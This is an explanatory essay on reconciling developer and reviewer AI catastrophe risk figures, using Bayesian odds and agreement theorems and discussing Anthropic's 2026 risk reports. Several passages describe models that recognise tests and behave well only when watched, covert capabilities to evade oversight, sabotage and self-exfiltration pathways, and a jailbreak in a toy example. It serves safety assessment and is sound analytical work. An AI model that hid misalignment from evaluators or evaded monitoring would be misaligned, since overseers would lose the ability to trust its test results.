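# Telling private evidence from differing priors when a developer's AI risk figure is lower than a reviewer's

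## Three reasons a developer's risk figure can be lower than a reviewer's

Developers of the most capable AI models publish assessments of the chance that those models will contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or an AI system sabotaging AI safety research. Outside reviewers assess the same models and sometimes reach higher risk figures. A risk figure is a stated probability, or a verbal rating standing in for one, that a defined catastrophe happens within a defined period. A developer's figure can be lower for three reasons. The developer may have private evidence, meaning test results or usage records that the reviewer has not seen. It may have started from a lower prior, the probability assigned before considering a given body of evidence. Or it may be showing incentive-driven optimism, meaning its figure is low because a low figure benefits it, whether or not anyone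 there is aware of this influence.

How a reviewer should respond depends on which of these reasons applies. Strong private evidence is a reason to move towards the developer's figure, while optimism is a reason to disregard that figure. If the two sides have different priors, more documents may not help much, and they have to debate the priors themselves.

### The invented case, in odds

Suppose a reviewer estimates a 2% chance that a certain model will cause a defined catastrophe in the coming year, while the developer estimates 0.1% for the same model and year.

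The difference is 1.9 percentage points, which sounds small. Odds give a better sense of it. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so the reviewer's 2% becomes 0.02/0.98, or 1 to 49, and the developer's 0.1% becomes 0.001/0.999, or 1 to 999. Dividing the reviewer's odds by the developer's gives 999/49, about 20.4. That ratio is the gap. Dividing the percentages would have given 20, nearly the same, because odds and probabilities almost coincide for rare events. The reason to prefer odds is that evidence acts on them by plain multiplication:

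odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor here is the probability of the evidence if the model will cause the catastrophe within the year, divided by the probability of the same evidence if it will not. Evidence with a Bayes factor below 1 lowers the risk estimate.

Suppose the developer runs sabotage tests and the model passes. A pass was 90% likely if the model will not cause the catastrophe, and 30% likely if it will, since the tests might miss the flaw. The Bayes factor is 0.3/0.9, or one third, so someone who started at the reviewer's odds of 1 to 49 ends at 1 to 147, a probability of about 0.7%. This result depends heavily on the 30%. Some models can recognise when they are being tested (evaluation awareness) and may behave well because of it. If that raises the 30% to 80%, the same pass lowers the reviewer's probability only from 2% to 1.8%.

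### One number, three unknowns

A stated figure is the end of a calculation, even when nobody wrote the calculation down:

stated odds = prior odds × Bayes factor of all the evidence × distortion

The distortion is 1 if a party's figure matches what its prior and evidence support, and less than 1 if the figure is lower than that. The reviewer sees only the left-hand side and cannot work out the unknowns from it, because many combinations of them produce the same value. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

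The table gives three histories for the invented developer. In each, the published record is mildly reassuring and divides everyone's odds by five. The reviewer started at 9.3% and moved to 2% after reading that record.

| | Prior | Published record | Private evidence | Distortion | Stated figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 9.3% | odds ÷ 5 | none | none | 2% |
| Developer with strong private evidence | 9.3% | odds ÷ 5 | odds ÷ 20.4 | none | 0.1% |
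| Developer with a lower prior | 0.5% | odds ÷ 5 | none | none | 0.1% |
| Developer with incentive-driven optimism | 9.3% | odds ÷ 5 | none | odds ÷ 20.4 | 0.1% |

Real cases probably mix the three causes. A developer would also say 0.1% if its prior odds were 2.7 times lower than the reviewer's, its private tests divided the odds by another 2.7, and it then leaned low by 2.7 again. On a logarithmic scale these factors add, so an analyst can assign each cause a share of the gap, here a third.

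The causes can also have opposite effects. Suppose the developer's private tests went badly and doubled its odds, and optimism then cut them by a factor of about 41. The stated figure is again 0.1%. A reviewer who assumed that a lower figure must reflect reassuring evidence would lower their own estimate, when the test results were a reason to raise it. The reviewer's 2% also depends on a prior and may be distorted, perhaps upward if raising alarms brings a reviewer attention.

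The causes overlap more than the table shows. Optimism can enter before any final adjustment, since an analyst who wants a low answer can choose a low prior or decide that a clean test is very informative. Two parties can also read the same document and move in opposite directions. Zvi Mowshowitz gave an example in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in August 2026. Anthropic offered its arguments as support for a low rating. Mowshowitz assumed that these were the best arguments the company could find, had expected stronger ones, and came away modestly less confident that the risk was low. The two sides disagreed about what arguments of that quality indicate, and neither was using private evidence. Their disagreement belongs with differing priors because it comes from assumptions that each side already held.

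### Mismatched definitions and plain errors

Before any of this, the reviewer has to establish that the two figures answer the same question. Often they may not.

Suppose both parties believe there is a 2% chance that the model will, within the year, sabotage safety research badly enough to make a later disaster much likelier. Both also believe that one such act in ten would lead to mass deaths within the same year. The reviewer counts the sabotage as the catastrophe and reports 2%. The developer counts only the deaths and reports 0.2%. The odds are 1 to 49 and 1 to 499, a tenfold gap, even though the parties agree on how likely each event is. If the developer in the invented case used the narrower definition for its 0.1%, the reviewer's figure under that definition would be 0.2%, and the gap left to explain would be a factor of about 2 instead of 20.4.

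Published risk assessments do not all measure the same quantity. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes. Anthropic's August 2026 report centres on what Mowshowitz (thezvi) describes as the total expected catastrophic harm remaining after mitigations. Expected harm multiplies probability by severity, so it is not directly comparable with a reviewer's bare probability. The misalignment part of that report also excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes by the model. Mowshowitz would include harm that an AI system causes incidentally while pursuing something else, and he is inclined to call the overall risk "medium" where Anthropic calls it "low". Some of that difference could come from scope, but the two labels don't show how much.

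The two figures may also cover different periods. A steady risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 1% over ten years, which is another tenfold gap without any disagreement about the risk. Assessments can also be out of date by the time they are published. The pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) was based largely on evidence up to 20 August but was published on 28 October, and the August 2026 report covers the position as of 15 July. A reviewer writing in the autumn may know of incidents that happened after the developer's cutoff. The figures can also cover different models, since the August report includes "Model 2", an internal system that Anthropic does not plan to release.

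The two figures may also use different baselines. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic considers both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk, meaning what they add in a world where other developers' models exist anyway. The marginal figure will usually be smaller, so a reviewer who compares it with an absolute estimate creates a gap, because the marginal figure leaves out the risk that would exist without Anthropic's models.

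Assumptions about safeguards deserve the most suspicion and should be checked first, because an error in them can be mistaken for a difference of judgement. Anthropic runs classifiers, automatic filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company ran contractors' conversations without those filters from May 2025 until April 2026. During that period, in February 2026, Anthropic rated chemical and biological risk "very low", which it later revised to "low". A reviewer who disputed the February rating at the time could have spent weeks on priors and incentives, when part of the explanation was that a safeguard was off and the people writing the assessment did not know.

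In the invented case, assume that the developer and reviewer mean the same event, severity, period and safeguards, that neither has made a slip, and that the gap is still 20.4.

### What developers publish in late 2026

Most published ratings are in words, and the wording can change from one report to the next. Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk, the risk that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, are an example. In October 2025 Bowman and colleagues called the risk from Claude Opus 4 "very low, but not completely negligible". In April 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August the company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

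The reason for the August change bears on which term of the calculation had moved. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In the passages thezvi quotes from the report, Anthropic maintained that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" but chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had increased.

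Incidents that make a developer trust its own reasoning less can coherently raise its risk figure a good deal, even if no step of the reasoning changes. Suppose an argument, if sound, puts the risk at 0.01%, but there is a 5% chance that it is unsound, in which case the risk is 2%. The overall figure is then about 0.11%, and nine tenths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. A reviewer who saw only that the developer's word for the risk had changed could not tell whether the cause was lower trust in the reasoning or bad test results.

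If a developer describes its risk in words, the reviewer can't compute the gap between their estimates or tell how much evidence would explain it. Mowshowitz doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions. Suppose a reviewer at 2% guesses that "very low" means something between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The reviewer's odds are then between about 2 and 204 times the developer's. One decent test result could explain a factor of 2, but few safety tests could provide strong enough evidence to explain a factor of 204.

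A rating can also stay the same while the estimate behind it changes, as acknowledged in the April 2026 wording, or while the evidence for it weakens. A post on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), observed that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research and development at "low" but with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Models already score near the top of a saturated test, so a further result gives little evidence of how far their abilities now extend. In the terms used above, the test's Bayes factor has moved towards 1.

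Verbal risk ratings also can't be added up. Anthropic split its misalignment assessment into parts and rated one of them, the risk that somebody deliberately engineers a misaligned model, as "low". If the total is a sum of expected harms, it cannot be smaller than any one part, so thezvi objected that the overall risk had to be at least "low" and that the arguments could not support "very low". Anyone could quickly check this if the ratings were numbers, but with verbal ratings Anthropic could reply that the part is near the bottom of "low" and that the total rounds down, and no outsider could show otherwise.

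Parties who agree on a rating can still have different estimates. Two parties at 2% and 0.1% might both write "very low", and the rating would not show the 20.4-fold difference in their odds. Parties can also disagree about the argument for a rating rather than its level. When the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February section on automated research, it found that the report did not adequately support its "very low" conclusion. That finding could be true even if the rating were right.

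### What the EU Code asks for

European rules do not require developers to give numbers. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models. Under its Measure 3.4, signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, using methods that are at least state of the art. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the estimate should use findings from the earlier steps, such as model evaluations and risk modelling.

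Signatories may express a risk estimate as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate form, and the estimate may be quantitative, qualitative or something in between. The examples in the measure include a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a pairing of "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. Only with the last of these could a reviewer calculate the gap between the developer's figure and their own, and the result would be a range.

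Other measures would help more with the diagnosis. Under Measure 4.1, signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable using a safety margin that accounts for factors including the historical accuracy of similar assessments and the chance that tests missed some of a model's abilities. They apply the margin to the decision rather than the estimate, which suits a reviewer because a figure that already includes caution is harder to compare with other figures. Under Measure 7.2, signatories give a detailed justification for accepting the risk and name the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. But this material goes into a report to the EU's AI Office, so an outside reviewer will usually have to ask the developer for its probability and the prior behind it.

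## What the two sides can learn by exchanging figures alone

A developer that won't show its test results may still be willing to exchange risk figures. The reviewer says 2%, the developer says 0.1%, and each considers the other's figure and states a new one. They can repeat this as often as they like. Economists and statisticians have studied such exchanges since the 1970s and have shown that under certain conditions the two figures must end up equal. If the reviewer's and developer's figures never become equal, at least one of the conditions probably fails, though it takes more work to find out which.

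### Aumann's theorem

The basic result is Robert Aumann's 1976 proof that two people must hold the same probability for an event if three conditions are met. First, they have a common prior, meaning that with the same information they would hold the same probabilities. Second, both are Bayesians, so on learning something they multiply their odds by its Bayes factor. Third, their current probabilities for the event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both figures, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two people have entirely different evidence and show each other none of it.

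The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a short proof in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2015). It starts with a list of every situation the world might be in. The developer's evidence narrows this list to a group of situations that the developer cannot tell apart. Different evidence would have left a different group, so the whole list divides into developer groups. The reviewer's possible evidence divides the same list in another way. S is the smallest set of situations that both sides commonly know to include the true one. It can be divided into whole developer groups or into whole reviewer groups.

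If it is common knowledge that the developer's figure is 0.1%, it must be 0.1% in every developer group inside S. The probability of catastrophe across S is an average over those groups, so it is also 0.1%. By the same argument, if the reviewer's figure of 2% is common knowledge, the probability across S is 2%. With a common prior, the probability of catastrophe across S can have only one value, so the two figures cannot both be common knowledge.

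### An exchange with nine possible situations

Aumann's theorem covers figures that are already common knowledge. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows that two people can make their probabilities common knowledge by taking turns stating them, provided that only finitely many situations are possible.

Suppose there are nine equally likely situations, numbered 1 to 9, and a catastrophe happens only in situations 3 and 4. The developer can tell from its evidence whether the true situation is in the group 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. The reviewer's evidence divides the list into 1–4, 5–8 and 9 instead. Each side knows how the other's evidence divides the list, but not which group the other has narrowed it down to. The true situation is 1.

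| Speaker | Figure | Why | What everyone now knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1/3 | One of situations 1–3 is a catastrophe | It is in 1–6, because in 7–9 the developer would have said 0 |
| Reviewer | 1/2 | Two of situations 1–4 are catastrophes | It is in 1–4, because in 5 or 6 the reviewer would have said 0 |
| Developer | 1/3 | One of situations 1–3 is a catastrophe | It is in 1–3, because in 4 the developer would have said 1 |
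| Reviewer | 1/3 | One of situations 1–3 is a catastrophe | Nothing new, and the two sides agree |

The developer never changed its figure, but repeating it changed the reviewer's mind. In situation 4, the developer would have known after hearing 1/2 that the catastrophe was certain, so by repeating 1/3 it ruled that situation out. A developer that sticks to its figure after hearing the reviewer's may therefore be giving the reviewer new information.

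The example also shows how demanding common knowledge is. Before anyone speaks, both sides know that situation 9 is not the true one, but this is not common knowledge. The reviewer thinks situation 4 is possible. In 4, the developer would think 5 is possible; in 5, the reviewer would think 7 is possible; and in 7, the developer would think 9 is possible. So the set S starts out as all nine situations.

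### How much talk agreement needs

Each announcement that gives either side new information splits at least one group of situations, and a finite list can be split only a limited number of times. *A Note on Prediction Markets* (Dawid and Mortera, 2018) gives the limit from the 1982 paper, which is that agreement takes at most as many rounds as the number of possible findings for the developer plus the number for the reviewer. In the example, each side has three possible findings, so agreement takes at most six rounds.

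Dawid and Mortera also simulated a richer exchange, in which one expert knew 11 facts about a car, another knew 9 different facts, and both had to predict its price. On their own they predicted $40,620 and $30,630, while all 20 facts together gave $39,740. The experts shared only their predictions, and by the tenth round both had reached that figure. This worked because both knew the exact statistical model that linked every fact to the price, so each could infer from the other's predictions what the other must have seen. A reviewer has no such model of a developer's test results.

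In 2005 Aaronson proved a limit that does not grow with the number of possible findings, which matters when a developer could have found any of millions of things. Two honest Bayesians with a common prior can, with high probability, bring their figures within a distance ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits (yes-or-no answers), however much each side knows. For a distance of 10 percentage points, 1/ε² is 100.

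The bound is less helpful for rare catastrophes because it measures disagreement as the difference between two probabilities. The invented figures of 2% and 0.1% are less than 2 percentage points apart, so by a standard of 2 points the parties already agree. To bring them within 0.05 points, ε has to be 0.0005, and 1/ε² is 4 million. That is only an upper limit, so the parties might get that close much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

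### Agreement without pooled evidence

Two sides can also agree without having combined what they know. Suppose a developer runs one of two safety filters, A or B, and has not said which. The reviewer has found a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a filter, and knows which of the two filters it defeats. The developer doesn't know that. There are four equally likely situations:

1. The developer runs A and the jailbreak defeats A.
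2. The developer runs A and the jailbreak defeats B.
3. The developer runs B and the jailbreak defeats A.
4. The developer runs B and the jailbreak defeats B.

The jailbreak works in situations 1 and 4. The developer can tell 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, and the reviewer can tell 1 and 3 from 2 and 4. Whatever the truth is, each side is left with one situation in which the jailbreak works and one in which it doesn't, so each says 1/2. Neither learns anything from hearing this, however many times they repeat it. If they told each other which filter is in use and which filter the jailbreak defeats, they would know for certain whether it works. *Agreeing to agree* (Lehrer and Samet, 2011) has an example with the same structure, in which each of two firms knows only whether it is profitable itself, and the event is that both are profitable or neither is.

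Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare. With probability 1, one step of their process takes both sides to the figure they would have reached by pooling their evidence. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* uses dice to show why. Two people each roll a fair die in private and estimate the chance that the numbers match. Both say 1/6 whatever they rolled, and neither learns anything. If the dice are slightly loaded, so that the chances of the faces range from 16.4% to 17.0%, each roll gives a different estimate, and anyone who hears "17.0%" knows that the speaker rolled a six.

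This gives a reviewer reason to worry, because the information is in the third digit of the figure. If the speaker rounded to the nearest whole percentage, most rolls would produce the same "17%" and the listener would again learn almost nothing. A verbal rating such as "low" is even coarser, so this mathematically rare exception may be common in practice.

Equal figures can also mean that both sides should move their figures further. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) gives the example of two doctors who each put the chance that a patient is healthy at 90%, one from a scan and the other from a blood test. Someone who saw both results would be more than 90% confident. Similarly, suppose a developer and a reviewer both start at 2%, and each privately runs a different, independent test that divides the odds by five. Both now say 0.4%, but they would say 0.08%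 if they had both results.

How far the two sides should move depends on how much their evidence overlaps, which they can't tell from the figures. In an example from the LessWrong review, two people each see one of two flips of a biased coin, without knowing whether they saw the same flip. Both say there is a 90% chance that the coin favours heads. After exchanging figures, they settle on about 94%. If they compared notes, they would settle on 90% if they had seen the same flip and about 99% if they had seen different flips. A reviewer who hears a developer's figure is in a similar position, because some of the developer's evidence may be published material that the reviewer has already counted.

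### Why a foreseeable gap needs another explanation

The most useful result for diagnosis comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who proved in *Disagreement is unpredictable* (2002) that if two people have a common prior, neither can publicly state whether the other's next figure will be above or below their own current one. A reviewer who could truthfully announce "your next figure will be below mine" would already expect a well-informed person to come out lower, and should have lowered their own figure before speaking. The result holds at any point in a conversation, even if the other side is gathering new private evidence in the meantime, so it suits a dispute with a developer who keeps running tests.

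In the nine-situation example, when the reviewer says 1/2, they think there is a 3/4 chance that the developer will reply 1/3 and a 1/4 chance that it will reply 1. The result allows the most likely reply to be lower than the reviewer's figure, as it is here, but the average of the possible replies, weighted by probability, must equal 1/2.

The word "publicly" is important too. At the start, the developer can work out privately that the reviewer will answer 1/2, which is above its own 1/3. But it can't announce this without changing the answer. In situations 4–6 it would have expected a reply averaging 1/6, so saying "I expect you to be higher" would reveal that the true situation is one of 1–3. The reviewer would then answer 1/3, and the prediction would be wrong.

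In the invented case, suppose the reviewer publicly expects the developer to stay well below 2%, the developer publicly expects the reviewer to stay well above 0.1%, and both are right each time. Private evidence alone can't produce a gap that both sides foresee. It may still explain part of the gap, but something else must also be keeping the figures apart, such as different priors or one side deliberately reporting a figure higher or lower than it believes.

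The test is stricter if the reviewer has no private evidence. Dawid and Mortera use the word "expert" for someone who started with the same probabilities as you and has seen at least everything you have. When you hear an expert's probability, you should adopt it. An honest developer with the same prior is an expert in this sense to a reviewer who works only from the published record, so the reviewer should go straight from 2% to 0.1%. A reviewer who stays at 2% must doubt that the developer is honest, that it reasons well or that it shares their prior.

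Most reviewers will be unsure whether the developer is an expert in this sense, so their estimate should fall somewhere between the developer's figure and their own. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, point out that a rational estimate is a weighted average of what one would think if the complicating factors were present and if they were absent. Suppose a reviewer would adopt 0.1% from an expert and would otherwise keep their own 2%. If they think the developer is equally likely to be an expert or not, they should say 1.05%. If they move only to 1.9%, they are giving the developer about a 5% chance of being an expert. This calculation may show reviewers that they trust the developer much less than they would have said.

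### Doubts about the conditions

In theory, rational disagreements should wander at random until they end in agreement, but Aaronson observes that hardly any disagreement in history has done so. Some economists take this as a reason to reject the common prior. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, quotes a 1995 argument by Stephen Morris that people who seem rational disagree in public all the time, so an assumption that rules this out will fail to explain important features of the world.

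Lederman replies that Aumann's proof also depends on assumptions about what the two sides commonly know, so the common prior may not be to blame. They must commonly know which prior they share, that both update it by Bayes' rule and only on true information, and that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. Lederman constructs cases in which two people share a prior and know each other's figures, but still disagree because one of these assumptions is slightly weakened.

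This could easily happen in the invented case. Suppose both sides started at 9.3% and the developer's strong private tests took it to 0.1%. The reviewer wrongly believes that the developer started at 0.5% and has no private evidence. The published record alone would have taken such a developer to 0.1%, so the reviewer learns nothing from the figure and stays at 2%. The gap is now stable and both sides can foresee it, even though they started with the same prior about the model and reported their figures honestly.

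The assumption that the information is true can also fail. In February 2026, Anthropic's assessors rated biological risk without knowing that a safeguard was off. A reviewer who remembers this has a reason to discount a developer's figure even if they don't doubt the developer's honesty or prior.

Cowen and Hanson defend the theorem against the charge that it is too idealised to matter. They argue that if each party thinks there is only a small chance that they have misunderstood each other, their figures should still differ only a little. Not everyone in an organisation has to be rational, either. Cowen and Hanson imagine a company full of biased employees whose chief executive treats what they say merely as data, corrects for their biases and issues the official statement. Such statements should not persistently disagree with those of a similarly run company. AI developers may not produce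 their risk reports this way.

Cowen and Hanson attribute most disagreement to self-favouring priors, which lead each person to think that they reason better than others do. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Because people disapprove of such priors in others, Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest. By "dishonest" they mean that people break the standards of reasoning they expect of others, usually without noticing, not that they lie. A developer may think that outsiders don't understand its models, and a reviewer may think that nobody who works for the developer can judge the risk objectively. Each can then dismiss the other's figure, and the gap will stay open however many times they exchange figures.

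The two sides may also disagree about what a test result means, and sharing more evidence may not resolve this. Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) cite a classic result that Bayesians with common priors should converge as information accumulates. But Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz proved that even a very small uncertainty about how the evidence relates to the truth can leave two people far apart after they have seen an unlimited amount of the same evidence.

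Evaluation awareness gives a simple example. Suppose both sides start at 2% and both watch the model pass one sabotage test after another. As before, a safe model passes each test 90% of the time and a dangerous one 30%, but here a dangerous model that recognises the tests passes as often as a safe one. Let q be the chance that a dangerous model would recognise the tests. After n passes the Bayes factor is

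q + (1 − q) × (1/3)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as passes accumulate, so the Bayes factor can never fall below q. A developer who puts q at 5% ends up with a risk figure of about 0.1%, while a reviewer who is sure that a dangerous model would recognise the tests stays at 2%. The difference in q explains the whole gap in this invented example, because both parties began with the same risk figure and saw the same results. A thousand more passes would not close the gap. Their priors differ about the tests, and a reviewer who asked only for the developer's starting risk figure would miss that.

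### Reading several rounds of revised figures

A reviewer who has kept a record of several exchanges of figures with a developer can prove almost nothing from it. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) shows that any finite sequence of stated probabilities could be the start of a conversation between two Bayesians with a common prior. They could both say 1/4 several times and then suddenly both say 3/4, or each stick to a different figure for any number of rounds and then agree. The only exception is when one side says 0% or 100% and the other doesn't agree at once, in which case at least one of them is not being rational.

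Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet (2022), in *Monologues, dialogues, and common priors*, found a way to refute a common prior from the figures alone, but it requires a conversation that never ends. Their test adds up the differences between the two sides' figures over all the rounds. If both sides' figures stay away from 0% and 100%, and each side's record makes sense as one person's learning, then the record fits a common prior exactly when this total is finite. A constant gap of 1.9 percentage points adds up to 19 points after ten rounds and 190 after a hundred, and the total keeps growing without limit. A reviewer can only collect a record with a finite number of rounds, so they cannot use this test to rule out a common prior.

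A record can be possible and still very unlikely, though. If all the conditions hold, the average of the replies that could follow a figure must equal that figure. So after the developer says 0.1%, the reviewer's possible replies must average 0.1%, and the chance of a reply of 2% or more is at most 0.1/2, or one in twenty. The chance that the reviewer goes back to 2% three times, each time after hearing 0.1% again, is at most 1 in 8,000. Anyone who expected a stable gap if the conditions failed would then have strong evidence that they do fail.

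That evidence doesn't show which condition failed. A developer would keep saying 0.1% whether it had a lower prior or its incentives had made it optimistic. The record would also look the same if the reviewer had never taken the developer's figure seriously. The reviewer also doesn't learn how much of the gap comes from private evidence, which may be a large part of it or none.

Convergence is also easy to misread. Suppose the reviewer goes from 2% to 1.5% to 1%, while the developer goes from 0.1% to 0.2% to 0.4%. This looks more like haggling than progress, because each side could have predicted at every round that the other would stay on its own side of the gap, which Hanson's result rules out. The LessWrong review also distinguishes splitting the difference from a real exchange of this kind, in which each person works out what the other must have seen to hold that view. Satopää showed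 that a method which always lands strictly between two differing forecasts cannot in practice make full use of the information behind them. For example, two tests that each lower the risk may justify a figure below both sides' estimates, which the parties would never reach by compromise.

It would be a better sign if the figures crossed. In Dawid and Mortera's simulation, the expert who began with the higher car price had the lower one by the third round. If a developer heard the reviewer's figure and then gave a higher one, the reviewer would have some reason to think that the developer was learning from the exchange. This would not be conclusive, because the developer might have run new tests between rounds or chosen its figure for effect.

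The reviewer can learn more by also asking what the developer's estimate was before it saw the results of its private tests. Suppose the developer says 0.5%, which is odds of 1 to 199. Its current odds are 1 to 999, so by its own account the tests lowered the odds by a factor of about five. Applying the same factor to the reviewer's odds of 1 to 49 gives about 1 to 246, or 0.4%. The remaining fourfold gap would come from the two sides' different estimates before the tests. The reviewer would still be taking the factor of five on trust, without knowing whether any test the developer could have run is that informative.

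## Checking whether unseen evidence could be strong enough to explain the gap

Even without access to confidential evidence, a reviewer can work out how strong the developer's private evidence would have to be to explain the gap, and whether any test the developer could have run would provide evidence that strong. The evidence must also bear on what the two sides disagree about, so the reviewer should identify that first.

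### Splitting both figures into factors

For a model to cause a catastrophe, it must be capable of doing so and disposed to try, the safeguards must fail, and catastrophic harm must follow. The risk figure is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. In the invented case, the two sides might fill in the chain like this:

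| | Capable | Disposed to try | Safeguards fail | Catastrophe follows | Risk figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 50% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 2% |
| Developer | 50% | 2% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Ratio | 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 20 |

The ratios multiply to 20 rather than 20.4 because the chain uses probabilities instead of odds. Disposition accounts for about three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Private tests showing that the model is bad at hacking would not explain the gap, because the developer's capability estimate is no lower than the reviewer's.

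The reviewer's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and the developer's 2% is odds of 1 to 49. To explain the gap, evidence about disposition would have to divide the odds by 12.25, a little more than the factor of 10 between the two percentages.

One chain is rarely enough, because the factors differ between pathways to catastrophe. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic stated, for each of several pathways, how much reassurance came from the model's capabilities, from its goals and values, from the company's ability to detect and respond, and from anything specific to that pathway. The evidence was strongly reassuring about pathways that require long, reliable execution without detection, and less so about one-off actions. The whole gap between two parties' figures could therefore come from one-off actions, even if they agree about the longer pathways.

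The capability factor also offers less reassurance than it once did. According to the summary of Bowman's (2025) talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, work on that report showed that current models can already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitors them. A developer who gives such a model a very low risk figure must be relying mostly on the model's disposition and on safeguards.

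### The chain in Anthropic's August 2026 report

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains a formal chain of this kind. It defines total risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations after mitigation. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave.

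Anthropic first separates out two parts of the total. Claim 7 covers harm that comes by some route other than eight listed pathways, which include undermining safety research, planting backdoors in code and a model copying itself out of the company's control. Claim 8 covers misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose. The rest is naturally emerging misalignment that acts through the eight pathways. Anthropic divides this into known misalignment, which it has reason to think exists, and two unknown kinds. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each kind,

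risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm left unmitigated

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | No separate rating | Low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

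The probability column corresponds roughly to disposition and the mitigation column to safeguards. Capability has no column and enters mainly through Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to get round the oversight Anthropic relies on). In many of the later claims, Anthropic infers that misalignment is rare or mild from not having seen worse. That inference holds only if the models could not have hidden worse misalignment. As thezvi notes, Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

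A shared assumption like this can make one disagreement look like several. Suppose a reviewer doubts Claim 1 and therefore puts the probability, the harm and the unmitigated fraction each about 2.7 times higher than the developer does, which makes the total about 20 times higher. The comparison would show three moderate disagreements, but evidence about covert capabilities could settle all three.

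Because thezvi took the claims one at a time, his commentary can serve as a factor-by-factor comparison. He thought Claim 1 was probably true for now, accepted Claim 3 under Anthropic's definitions, and was sceptical of parts of Claim 5. He rejected Claim 6, arguing that any pervasive misalignment that is still unknown has escaped detection and so has probably escaped mitigation too. He also rejected Claim 7, arguing that the eight pathways Anthropic has planned for are a poor guide to the ones it has not thought of. Most of his disagreement is therefore about safeguards and missing pathways. Evidence about what the company's monitoring catches might help resolve it, but another clean alignment test would do little.

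A reviewer can examine a chain like this without the underlying test results. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they based METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

### How informative a passed test can be

Suppose private tests of the model explain the whole invented gap. The developer's results must then divide the reviewer's odds by 20.4, a Bayes factor of 1/20.4, or about 0.05. This requires the results to be about 20 times more likely if the model is safe than if it is dangerous, where "dangerous" means that it will cause the catastrophe within the year.

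A test might catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones. A safe model would then pass 95% of the time and a dangerous one 20% of the time, so a pass would divide the odds that a model is dangerous by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. That would lower the reviewer's estimate from 2% to about 0.43%, still more than four times the developer's figure.

Removing the false alarms entirely would raise the 4.75 only to 5, because the test is limited by how many dangerous models it misses. For one pass to explain the whole gap, the test would have to catch more than 95% of dangerous models.

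Two tests of the weaker kind would be enough if they were independent. Passing both would divide the odds by 4.75 × 4.75, or about 22.6, and lower a 2% probability to about 0.09%. But independence means that a dangerous model that passes one test is no more likely than other dangerous models to pass the next, and evaluation awareness could easily make that false.

Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that a dangerous model recognises both tests and behaves well in both. Otherwise it passes each with probability 0.2, as before. The chance that it passes both is

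0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2² = 0.328

A safe model passes both with probability 0.95², about 0.90. The two passes therefore divide the odds by only about 2.75, and the reviewer's figure falls to 0.74% instead of 0.09%.

As with the earlier run of sabotage tests, further tests of the same kind hardly help. With a 0.3 chance of recognition, the passes can divide the odds by at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, so they cannot lower the reviewer's figure below about 0.6%.

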